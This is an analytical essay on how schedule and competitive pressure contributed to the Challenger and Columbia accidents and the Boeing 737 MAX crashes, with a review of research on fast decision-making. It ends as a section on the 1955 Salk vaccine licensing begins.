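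NASA probably caused some of the damage itself. To check that the rings sealed, technicians pumped air between them before each flight. From early 1984 they used a higher pressure in the joints between segments, which made the test more reliable but blew holes in the putty that let flame reach the rings. These joints were damaged on only one of the first nine flights but on six of the next 15. The Rogers Commission found that nobody at NASA had analyzed the trend.

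In April 1985, a seal failed in a different joint, at the rocket's nozzle. The first ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the gas burned the second ring too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, responded by imposing a launch constraint, which holds up flights until someone has solved the problem or justified flying with it. He then waived the constraint for six consecutive flights before Challenger, and nobody told the senior managers above Marshall that it existed.

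This is weaker evidence about the accident than it seems, because the constraint covered the nozzle joint and Challenger was lost through a joint between segments. Mulloy testified that waiving the constraint meant presenting the latest data at each readiness review and showing that the earlier reasoning still held. He blamed the nozzle failure on a leak test done at too low a pressure, which could miss a faulty seal. The joints between segments were already tested at a higher pressure. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked him why the calculation of maximum damage should be trusted for one joint if it had been wrong for the other.

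On 31 July, Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, warning that a similar failure in a joint between segments could kill the crew. The company set up a task force, whose members soon complained that other departments were obstructing them. In October, Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, began a report with the word "HELP!" In December, Thiokol asked Marshall to list the O-ring problem as closed, although the company had not fixed the problem. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, later said he did this because he was asked to.

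### The evening of 27 January

NASA called off a launch on 27 January because of high crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. At about 2:30 p.m. Florida time on the 27th, Ebeling gathered his colleagues in Utah to discuss the forecast. Updated figures soon put the overnight low at 22°F and the launch temperature at about 26°F (-3°C). The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, in January 1985. Gas had leaked past the first ring on that flight and left soot that Boisjoly described as black as coal.

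At 5:45, Thiokol and Marshall held a first telephone conference. According to the Rogers Commission, Thiokol thought NASA should wait until noon or the afternoon to launch. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, took this as advice to delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed looking into.

The main conference began at 8:45. Thiokol's engineers had faxed their charts, some handwritten and finished that evening. Boisjoly explained why cold rings would seal more slowly, and Lund gave the company's recommendation not to launch until the seals were at 53°F or warmer.

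Marshall's managers attacked the reasoning. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, so cold could not be the whole explanation. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had leaked much more. When asked to put a number on the danger, he said he couldn't and had been trying since October to get better data. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster program, for his view, and Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch.

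Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He said NASA might not be able to fly until April under such a rule. He could not remember exactly when he made the remark about April, and he had met nobody outside the room in Florida who heard it, so the people in Utah may never have known about it.

At about 10:30, Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues. They took about 30 minutes. Jerry Mason, the senior executive present, opened by saying they had to make a management decision. Two engineers, Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing their case. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they felt nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management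 hat, and the four executives made the decision without the engineers.

Thiokol's managers gave two reasons for launching. The first O-ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the worst earlier case and still seal, and if it did fail, the second ring would be in position to take over. The tests behind the first reason used rings with pieces cut out of them, which showed little about how a cold ring would behave. The second reason relied on a backup that NASA had officially stopped counting on in 1982.

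The conference resumed at about 11:00, and Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. At Kennedy, Allan McDonald of Thiokol kept arguing with the NASA managers. He testified that he could understand their doubts about 53°F but not why they would fly below 40°F, which he understood to be the lowest temperature the motor was qualified for. He told them he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. At about 11:30, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program. They discussed ice on the launch pad and the ships that would recover the boosters but didn't mention the O-rings.

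How serious a delay seemed that evening depended on whether people thought they were deciding about one launch or setting a rule for all of them. Waiting for the afternoon, or for a warmer day, would have done NASA little harm. Accepting 53°F as the minimum temperature for every flight would have disrupted the winter schedule for years, and Mulloy's remark about April suggests that this was what worried him. NASA could have postponed the one launch and argued about the rule afterwards.

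### Who had to prove what

Before a normal launch, the contractor had to convince NASA that its hardware was ready. Boisjoly testified that for Challenger, the engineers had to prove that it wasn't. Lund said that in his years of dealing with Marshall, he had always had to defend his company's readiness to fly. That evening, he said, he tried to prove that the motor would fail and could not. He realized only days later that the roles had switched.

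The burden of proof mattered because neither side could meet it. Nobody had fired a full-sized motor with seals that cold, so nobody could show whether they would hold or fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that he could never have proved that all the seals would fail, because most of the boosters' joints did hold the next morning. The outcome therefore depended on what would happen if neither side proved its case, and under the usual rule the shuttle would have stayed on the ground.

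There was better evidence in the room than anyone used. The managers looked at the temperatures of the flights with damaged seals, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. They left out the flights without damage. The Rogers Commission put them back in:

| Temperature of the seals | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

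If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 24 flights would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 300. That slightly overstates the case, because all four flew after NASA raised the pressure of its leak test, which also caused damage. Six of the 15 flights from then on had damage to these joints, and the same calculation for those flights gives about 1 in 90. Damage is not the same as failure, and people easily find patterns once they know the outcome. Still, an engineer could have drawn up this table in an hour and used it to answer the objection about the flight at 75°F.

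Mason denied that pressure from Marshall had influenced him. He told investigators that Hardy's and Mulloy's comments "didn't make that much difference" and had probably affected junior engineers more than managers, who deal with people all the time. But Lund said that hearing Hardy was appalled made him wonder what he had missed. That sounds less like fear of losing a contract than deference to people who might know better, although the two are hard to tell apart, even for the person who feels them.

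The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. Solid testimony supports the findings about Marshall's urging and the engineers' opposition. The motive is a reasonable inference, since the executives received no new evidence about cold during the caucus, but neither Mason nor Lund admitted to it.

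### Did managers knowingly trade safety for the schedule?

The two official investigations blamed somewhat different failures. The Rogers Commission attributed much of the fault to poor communication, because the senior officials who approved the launch never heard about Thiokol's objections. The House Committee on Science and Technology found no evidence that telling them would have changed the outcome. It argued that information about the joint had reached every level of management, including NASA headquarters in a detailed briefing in August 1985, and that managers had failed for years to act on it. They put schedules and costs ahead of safety, and might have grounded the shuttle months earlier without the pressure to fly.

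*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarizes the Rogers Commission's case as the claim that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Whether they knew or only should have known matters a good deal.

When the sociologist Diane Vaughan began researching *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she expected to find that managers had broken rules to keep to the schedule, but she concluded that they had mostly followed them. Her explanation is normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because no disaster has yet followed. Engineers find something the design did not allow for, such as a burned ring. They analyze it, decide that the risk is acceptable, and write down why. When the next flight returns safely with similar damage, they treat the damage as expected, and only something worse will alarm them. On this account,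 by January 1986 the managers sincerely thought the joint was safe enough.

Much of the record supports her. NASA had called off a launch for crosswinds that same day, which managers willing to sacrifice safety to the schedule would have been unlikely to do. Hardy said he would not overrule the contractor. A written technical argument supported each decision to accept damage, and Thiokol's own engineers had accepted further flights after the leak of January 1985. Even Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying within the range of temperatures they had experience with. Marshall's managers could fairly ask why Thiokol had waited a year to propose a minimum temperature.

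Normalization explains other parts of the record less well. The danger had not become normal to Boisjoly, who warned of a loss of life six months before it happened, or to Ebeling, who thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors. It seems to have become most normal to the people with the authority to stop the flights. Normalization also doesn't explain why Thiokol asked to close a problem it had not solved. With the Centaur boosters, the schedule does seem to have openly displaced safety improvements that NASA's own staff had designed.

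Vaughan's account of what the managers knew is the more convincing one. There is no good evidence that anyone at Marshall or Thiokol believed the launch would probably kill the crew and went ahead to save time. But in her account, years of pressure to fly had shaped how much risk everyone regarded as normal, so the schedule could affect the decision without anyone thinking about it. The committee similarly found that the pressure was pervasive enough to change attitudes to safety. The accounts differ over whether managers were aware that they were trading safety for time. This affects the remedy, because replacing reckless managers would solve the problem only if recklessness had caused it.

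The 24 earlier successful flights probably did as much as the schedule to make the risk look acceptable. Even if each flight had a 1-in-25 chance of disaster, there would be a 38% chance of completing 24 flights safely.

### Columbia as a second test

After Challenger, the Reagan administration took the shuttle out of the commercial launch market. NASA no longer had to match Ariane's prices or schedules, which makes the loss of Columbia in 2003 a useful comparison.

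Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. Foam had been striking shuttles since the first flight, although the design did not allow for it, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a large piece hit one of the boosters. NASA kept flying while it studied the cause, and the deadline it set for that study fell after Columbia's launch.

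The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, found strong schedule pressure at NASA. The agency's leaders had committed to launching a section of the International Space Station called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. The station was far over budget, and meeting the date would show Congress and the White House that NASA could keep its word. Managers received a screen saver that counted down the seconds to the deadline. The board concluded that the date had influenced many decisions before Columbia's flight, and suggested that it might have subtly affected how managers handled the foam.

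While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. Managers refused because they saw no clear need for them. To get the pictures, the engineers had to show that the wing was damaged, which they could not do without the pictures. The accident investigation board recognized the same reversed burden of proof as in the 1986 Challenger decision. It also adopted much of Vaughan's explanation, and she contributed to its report.

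No rival was racing NASA to finish the station, so removing competition would not have relaxed the deadline. The pressure on Columbia was political and self-imposed. Schedule pressure can therefore do this kind of damage without competition, which makes Challenger weaker evidence about races in particular than people often assume. The two accidents are much better evidence that an organization under any steady pressure to fly can slide from requiring proof that a flight is safe to requiring proof that it is unsafe.

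NASA's safety staff should have resisted that slide. In 1986, nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the conference with Thiokol. The Rogers Commission found that Marshall had been cutting its safety staff while flights increased, and that safety offices at Marshall and Kennedy reported to the people whose work they checked. NASA responded by creating a headquarters safety office that reported directly to the agency's head. The Columbia board found that safety staff still depended on the shuttle program for much of their funding, so they were not really independent of it.

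The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority, with its own budget and no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would control the technical requirements, and only it could waive them. Under such a system, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint. NASA set up the authority under its chief engineer over the next two years. In 2006, NASA's new head, Michael Griffin, moved much of the authority's power to the engineering departments of its field centers. Their chain of command was still separate from that of the program managers, but it now ran through center directors, who also had to keep projects moving.

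That summer, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam might still come off part of its tank. Griffin overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and that a delay would force NASA to rush later flights before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010. The two officials recorded their objections but did not try to block the flight, and Discovery returned safely. The schedule was still one of the reasons for launching, but this time the objections had reached the person making the decision, and he had to give his reasons in public.

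## How did competition with Airbus shape the Boeing 737 MAX?

Boeing developed the 737 MAX, an update of a 1960s design, because Airbus was about to take one of its best customers. The update included flight software that played a central part in two crashes. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

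Much of the evidence about Boeing's decisions comes from the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Over 18 months, investigators obtained about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and others. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and they often write as if to prove wrongdoing. The emails and test results they reproduce are stronger evidence than their conclusions about motives.

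### A phone call from American Airlines

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its existing single-aisle jet with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing did not seem very worried at first. On 14 January 2011, James Albaugh, who ran its airliner business, told employees he doubted Boeing would put new engines on the 737. He thought it should probably build an entirely new small airliner, ready towards the end of the decade.

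That spring, Gerard Arpey, the chief executive of American Airlines, called his counterpart at Boeing, Jim McNerney. American had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, but it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. According to a New York Times account that the committee cites, Boeing would have to offer something similar soon or lose the business. On 20 July, American ordered 260 Airbus jets, including 130 A320neos. It also committed to 100 current 737s and 100 of a re-engined model that Boeing had not yet formally launched. Boeing launched it on 30 August, with commitments for 496 aircraft from five airlines.

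Re-engining was cheaper as well as quicker. Richard Aboulafia, an industry analyst, estimated at the time that it would cost about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new airliner. But Boeing already knew about the likely saving in January, when it still preferred a new aircraft. The difference by August was the threat of losing American Airlines, so this deadline would probably have relaxed if Airbus had stopped competing.

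Putting new engines on an old aircraft was not reckless in itself. Airbus was doing the same thing, and a proven design can have fewer unexpected problems than a new one. The approach was difficult for Boeing because the 737 had very little room under its wings.

### From bigger engines to MCAS

The 737 sits close to the ground because Boeing designed it when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted bags into the hold by hand. The engines on the previous model, the 737 Next Generation, cleared the ground by 17 inches, compared with 29 inches on Boeing's 757. The MAX's larger engines would not fit in the same place, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher.

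This changed how the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too high, the wing stalls, or loses lift. On the MAX, adding thrust when the nose was already high tended to push it higher. In a steep test turn that the FAA requires, pilots also felt the control column's resistance weaken as they pulled back, although the rules call for a smooth change in force.

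Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem. It then turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When MCAS received a high angle-of-attack reading, it moved the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

The first version of MCAS activated only at higher speeds, when both the angle of attack and the G-force were high, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing let MCAS work at lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. Despite these changes, Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.

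The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight. These sensors stick out from the fuselage, where birds and boarding bridges can hit them. CNN found at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. If the sensor in use wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down, and it could do so again after the pilots corrected it. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

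Before the 737 MAX entered service, Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, an Air Force refueling tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the control column.

### Four seconds to respond

Boeing's hazard assessment did not rate a false activation as dangerous enough to require a second sensor. That rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would treat the event as a runaway stabilizer, an emergency they already knew, and respond within four seconds, as FAA guidance presumed. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries later looked for studies supporting the guidance on reaction times and found none.

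In November 2012, two Boeing test pilots faced the failure in a simulator. One, helped by good teamwork, responded in about four seconds, while the other took more than ten and found the result catastrophic. An engineer asked colleagues whether they should raise the hazard rating, since some pilots might not recognize the problem quickly enough. Boeing did not raise it, although it recorded the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and Boeing replied that no rule required it to share those documents.

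A real sensor failure would also be more confusing than the simulator test, because it could set off several other warnings that seemed unrelated to the stabilizer. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would cope with these warnings together.

Other engineers came close to identifying the flaw. In December 2015, one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS malfunction. On 13 June 2016, a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to adjust the aircraft's trim, and the same engineer raised concerns again. In the discussion, a colleague wrongly said that MCAS would shut down immediately if it received faulty sensor data. Nine days after the flight, participants in a meeting decided that sensor failure did not require a redesign and that the small changes they approved needed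 no more flight tests.

Boeing told the committee that its experts and pilots had considered repeated MCAS activation and concluded that crews could manage it with familiar techniques. They may well have believed this, but Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the 2016 expansion of MCAS without knowing that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He said he had relied on his engineers' advice.

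### The price of simulator training

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without training in a simulator. The FAA grades this kind of training from A to E. Boeing aimed for level B, which pilots can complete with lectures or a computer course. Low training costs gave airlines that already flew 737s a reason to stay with Boeing instead of switching to Airbus.

In December 2011, a month before it applied to the FAA to certify the MAX, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest later had 200 firm orders and options for 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million. This gave Boeing a financial stake in the result of a safety review before anyone knew what training pilots would need for the finished aircraft.

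The training goal influenced later decisions. In 2013, Boeing employees worried that emphasizing MCAS as a new function could lead to more scrutiny and training. They agreed to call it MCAS inside the company but describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system, which also adjusted the stabilizer. A Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA approved the plan.

The same year, an engineer proposed a synthetic airspeed indicator, which uses a computer estimate of the aircraft's speed to help pilots check the measured speed. Boeing's 787 already had one. Managers rejected the idea because of its cost and the possibility that it would lead to simulator training. The device could have helped the Lion Air crew, whose failed sensor also produced false airspeed readings, but nobody can say whether it would have saved them.

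On 30 March 2016, Teal and the program's general manager approved the more powerful MCAS. A few hours later, Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know that MCAS had been made more powerful, and the committee could not determine whether Forkner knew.

Boeing announced in July 2014 that pilots would not need simulator training, two years before the FAA provisionally agreed. When some foreign airlines asked for it anyway, Forkner argued against it and talked at least one of them out of it. This is some of the clearest evidence that the commercial aim affected safety, because Boeing was discouraging a precaution that customers had asked for, not just avoiding an unnecessary requirement.

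### Countdown clocks and factory warnings

Senior managers on the MAX program kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to milestones such as the first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, the general manager, called it an "excitement generator" and said staff also had to be thorough. Large projects need schedules, so the clock is weak evidence of carelessness. It is more telling that Boeing gave Teal restricted stock options after the first flight in 2016 to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

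Boeing had also cut 2,000 hours from the program's avionics regression testing in 2012 to save money. Regression tests check whether a change has broken something that used to work. But the committee does not show that the extra testing would have exposed the problem with MCAS.

In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the MAX factory in Renton, Washington, warned the 737's general manager, Scott Campbell, that schedule pressure was harming quality. Pierson wrote that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. When they met in July, Pierson said the military would halt production over such problems. By Pierson's account, Campbell replied that the military was not a profit-making organization. Boeing continued to increase production.

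Pierson's warnings about the Renton factory are evidence that pressure to deliver aircraft had reached the factory floor, where it could cause accidents of a different kind from the MAX crashes. They do not explain the crashes very well, because MCAS was a design problem and the faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was a replacement that a Florida repair company had rebuilt.

### Flying on after the first crash

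After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA had to decide whether the MAX should keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. They first sent pilots notices on 6 and 7 November 2018 explaining how to handle a false nose-down command, but neither notice mentioned MCAS. The FAA had named MCAS in a draft but deleted the reference. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after some asked about it.

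In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying.

A rough calculation shows how officials might have found this acceptable. If 3,600 aircraft, roughly the number on order when the FAA certified the MAX, each flew for 40 years, fifteen crashes would average one for every 9,600 years of service by a single aircraft. Airlines had only about 250 MAXs when officials made this judgment, so the chance of another crash within six months would be a little over 1%.

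But the MAX had been in service for only 17 months when the first crash happened, and for most of that time the fleet was much smaller. On the same assumptions, the chance of any such crash in those months was about 2%. A single accident cannot establish a crash rate, but this one should have made officials suspect that their estimate was too low.

The FAA repeatedly said that it lacked the data to justify grounding the MAX. This put the burden of proof on those who thought the aircraft was unsafe, just as NASA had put it on Thiokol's engineers. The FAA did have some evidence, because Boeing had told the agency in December that the company had not tested the combined effects of the failures behind a false activation of MCAS, or redone its failure analysis after expanding the system.

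Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told congressional leaders in February 2019 that the Lion Air crash was a "one off" and blamed poor pilot performance. He later told the committee he was not familiar with the details of the agency's crash estimate. An internal FAA review that winter questioned some of the assumptions behind MCAS but found that Boeing had followed the rules. The review was still a draft when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

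There is little sign that competition with Airbus influenced the FAA's delay in grounding the MAX. The FAA had no competitor, although a grounding was costly for the companies it regulated. Southwest reportedly lost $67,000 a day for each MAX it could not fly. The delay looks more like NASA's slow response to foam strikes before the Columbia accident, with officials waiting for proof of danger while a fix was under way.

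### How much did competition explain?

Competition explains why Boeing built the MAX when it did and wanted it to fly so much like the old 737. It explains much less well why the design relied on a single sensor. The aircraft already had a second sensor, and there is no evidence that anyone left it unused in order to beat Airbus to market. The more direct cause was the belief that pilots would quickly deal with any failure.

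Boeing and the FAA both pointed to the pilots' performance after the crashes. The day before the Lion Air accident, another crew had the same failure on the same aircraft and landed safely. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognized the problem and told them to use the switches that cut power to the stabilizer. The failure was therefore survivable, but that crew had an extra pilot to help. Their captain did not record the use of the switches, so the next crew flew without knowing about it. A design that relied on pilots to diagnose an unfamiliar problem within seconds to prevent deaths needed much better evidence that they could.

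Boeing also had reasons other than Airbus to cut costs. The economist William Lazonick calculated that it spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares and $17.4 billion on dividends between 2013 and 2019, so it could have afforded more testing. Some current and former employees told the committee that financial concerns had begun to displace engineering ones after Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, long before Airbus launched the A320neo.

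However, Boeing probably did not knowingly accept a high risk of a crash to save money. By early 2020, the crashes had cost the company nearly $19 billion. Avoiding the largest possible payment to Southwest would have been worthwhile only if simulator training had less than about a 2% chance of preventing the disaster. This calculation leaves out other sales that Boeing might have lost, but the crashes cost so much more than the payment would have that its managers seem to have badly underestimated the danger.

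The way the FAA certifies aircraft helps explain why nobody corrected them. By November 2016, the agency had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, whose employees checked compliance on the FAA's behalf. In a survey of these employees that year, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure. At least four of the employees knew about the ten-second test. Yet keeping more of the work inside the FAA might not have been enough. When at least 18 FAA specialists, managers and pilots objected to how the MAX's rudder cable was protected, the agency's management overruled them.

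Boeing denied hiding MCAS. It said its employees had repeatedly told regulators about the system by name, described it as new, and explained that it had been expanded to work at low speeds. It also said FAA staff had watched the expanded version on test flights. The committee accepted that Boeing had disclosed some of this, but the international panel found that the information reached separate FAA groups in fragments and that Boeing had not updated some certification documents. In January 2021, Boeing admitted in a settlement with the US Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them, Forkner, of fraud the following year.

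Boeing made an untested assumption about pilots, and concealment and weak oversight kept the mistake from being corrected. Competition made that assumption valuable to the company. If Boeing had found that pilots needed practice with MCAS, it would have owed Southwest money and lost a selling point against Airbus. Its engineers asked the right questions, but their managers had strong reasons to accept reassuring answers.

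### Reform and the door plug

Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors and no longer activates repeatedly. In January 2020, the company recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. The FAA let the aircraft return to service that November.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. It also gives the FAA a say in which company employees may act on its behalf and penalizes managers who interfere with those employees' work.

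The new law required any airliner that the FAA certified after December 2022 to have a modern alerting system that helps crews prioritize warnings. Boeing's other airliners had one, but the 737 did not, because the FAA had accepted that adding it to the MAX would be impractical and expensive. Boeing missed the deadline with the smallest and largest versions of the MAX, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, and Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements. Boeing argued, with some merit, that different cockpits could confuse pilots who move between versions. But the same argument, used to keep the MAX like its predecessor, had caused trouble before.

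On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Flying's *Boeing Allowed to Increase 737 Max Production* reports that investigators linked the failure to missing bolts and to inadequate training and oversight at Boeing. The 2020 law had concentrated on aircraft design and certification, but this was a manufacturing failure, closer to what Pierson had warned about at Renton.

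The FAA responded by limiting MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. A cap weakens the motive to hurry, because a factory already at its limit cannot deliver more aircraft by skipping checks. It does not address haste in design, and it may not have restrained Boeing much at first, since production in 2024 fell well below the limit (Fortune, 2025).

In October 2025, after inspecting the production lines, the FAA raised the production cap to 42 a month. In May 2026, Boeing announced in *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026) that it had passed another FAA review and would reach 47 a month within a couple of months. An FAA spokesperson told AviationPros that inspectors had again reviewed the production lines extensively. According to CAPA's *Boeing testing production rate of 47 aircraft per month*, Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, was more cautious about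 the next increase, to 52 a month, which he expected to put more strain on the company.

Raising production in stages, with an inspection before each increase, is a clear improvement on what happened at Renton in 2018. But it still depends on the FAA being willing to refuse an increase. According to the Miami Herald, FAA head Bryan Bedford said in May 2026 that Boeing's success was important for the country and that he expected further increases within months. AirInsight's *737 MAX* reports that the FAA had also begun returning to Boeing's own representatives more of the authority to certify individual aircraft as fit to fly.

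## Can a decision be both fast and careful?

NASA and Boeing were both short of time when they made their mistakes, but that does not prove that speed caused them. In one well-known study, companies that decided quickly looked at more facts and options than companies that took longer, which is the opposite of what we would expect if speed itself did the damage.

*Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) examined eight microcomputer companies in 1984 and 1985, when IBM had recently entered the market and the technology was changing quickly. Eisenhardt's team interviewed all 53 senior executives and reconstructed ten major decisions, such as whether to develop a new product. The interviewers mostly asked what people had done and when, because executives' opinions about a past decision are less reliable. The decisions took between six weeks and four months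 at four of the companies, and between six and 18 months at the other four.

The fast teams used more information than the slow ones, most of it about the present. They followed orders, cash, inventory and competitors' moves daily or weekly, so they already knew the state of the business when a big choice came up. Eisenhardt suggests that this also trained their intuition, much as frequent feedback trains a chess player's. By contrast, executives at one slow company, which she calls Omicron, spent about six months on a forecast of technical trends.

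The fast teams also compared more options at once. Zap, a fast company that was running short of cash, negotiated with several possible partners while pursuing bank loans, venture capital and a stock offering. When its preferred partner walked away, it quickly made a deal with the next one, and the whole decision took three months. Presidential, a slow company, spent nine months on a single product plan. When the plan collapsed, the executives had no alternative ready and needed another five months to find one.

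When executives at the fast companies disagreed, they tried to reach a consensus, and if that failed, the chief executive decided. The slow teams tended to wait for everyone to agree or for a deadline to arrive. At Alpha, the chief executive worked alone on one product for most of a year. His colleagues rejected it less than a month before the annual meeting, and he then chose another product that nobody had seriously analyzed. Alpha's decision was hasty even though it took a year, so how long a decision takes is a poor measure of how much deliberation went into it.

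### The companies that are missing

The fast companies went on to do better. Sales at two of them grew by about half in the following year, while sales at Presidential fell by 30% and another slow company, Neutron, went bankrupt. Eisenhardt rightly calls this evidence "tenuous". Two of the fast companies were already growing and profitable, so good management may have produced both the speed and the profits. She also developed her theory from the same eight companies she used to support it.

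Any study of existing companies can also miss those that failed because they decided too quickly. If hasty decisions doubled the sales of half the companies that made them and bankrupted the rest, a researcher who visited the survivors would conclude that haste doubles sales. Eisenhardt reduced this problem by following her companies after the interviews, but a company that had decided quickly and failed before 1984 could not have been in her study. *Deciding Fast* (Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues, 2020) cites research by Forbes (2005) which, in contrast to Eisenhardt's, found that new companies that made fast strategic decisions were less likely to survive.

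Later studies suggest that the value of speed depends on the setting. In 1991, Judge and Miller found that fast deciders in every setting they studied considered many options at once, as Eisenhardt's fast deciders had. But speed was associated with better performance only in fast-changing markets.

Shepherd and colleagues studied one major decision at each of 117 British companies. One executive rated the speed of the decision and market conditions, and a second rated how well the decision had turned out. Overall, speed had no clear relationship with quality. In fast-changing markets, faster decisions turned out better where money and opportunities were plentiful, but worse where a false step could ruin the company. The researchers' explanation is that a company with spare resources can correct a bad choice. The survey covered only companies that had survived, and it cannot prove cause and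 effect, but the explanation fits the earlier point about irreversible decisions.

Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues (2023) found in *Fast and High-Quality Decision-Making* that top teams whose members constantly shared information tended to decide both quickly and well. They argue that such teams spend less time on internal politics and on working out what colleagues mean. At Boeing, it would have taken only minutes to tell the chief project engineer that the stronger MCAS relied on one sensor, but he approved it without knowing this.

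However, all of this research defines a good decision as one that achieved the company's aims. If a company rushed out a profitable product that injured bystanders, its executives could still rate the decision highly. The studies show that speed and thorough analysis are compatible, but not that fast companies are careful with other people's safety.

### How haste can feed itself

A company can also create the pressure it attributes to its rivals. Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning (2002), in *The speed trap*, followed an internet start-up for 19 months and concluded that its need to act fast came partly from its own past emphasis on speed. For instance, a company that wins customers by promising quick results may attract customers who expect the next results sooner. NASA similarly put pressure on itself by promising a flight rate.

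The start-up eventually went bankrupt. Many other internet companies failed in the same period, so its bankruptcy is only weak evidence that speed caused the failure, and one company is not enough to tell how common the trap is. But the case suggests a problem with asking whether a deadline would relax if the rival were gone. After years of racing, an organization may have made so many promises that it would keep hurrying anyway.

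*Organizational speed as a dynamic capability* (Dykes, Hughes-Morgan and colleagues, 2019) reviews the wider research and finds mixed results for speed. Dykes and colleagues criticize studies that look at only one kind of speed. They treat speed as a single capability that combines how quickly an organization notices a problem, decides what to do and carries out the decision. This view is useful for safety because an organization that notices problems early and acts on decisions promptly can finish sooner without spending less time on the evidence. Vaccine makers did this in 2020, but the US government had approved an earlier vaccine without an important piece of evidence.

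### The Salk vaccine and Cutter Laboratories

On 12 April 1955, the epidemiologist Thomas Francis announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine had been 80% to 90% effective against paralytic polio in a field trial involving about 1.8 million children. A committee of government advisers discussed the evidence for about two and a half hours. That afternoon, the US health secretary, Oveta Culp Hobby, signed licenses for five manufacturers. The charity that had paid for the trial had already ordered about $9 million worth of vaccine, so the companies had doses ready to ship.

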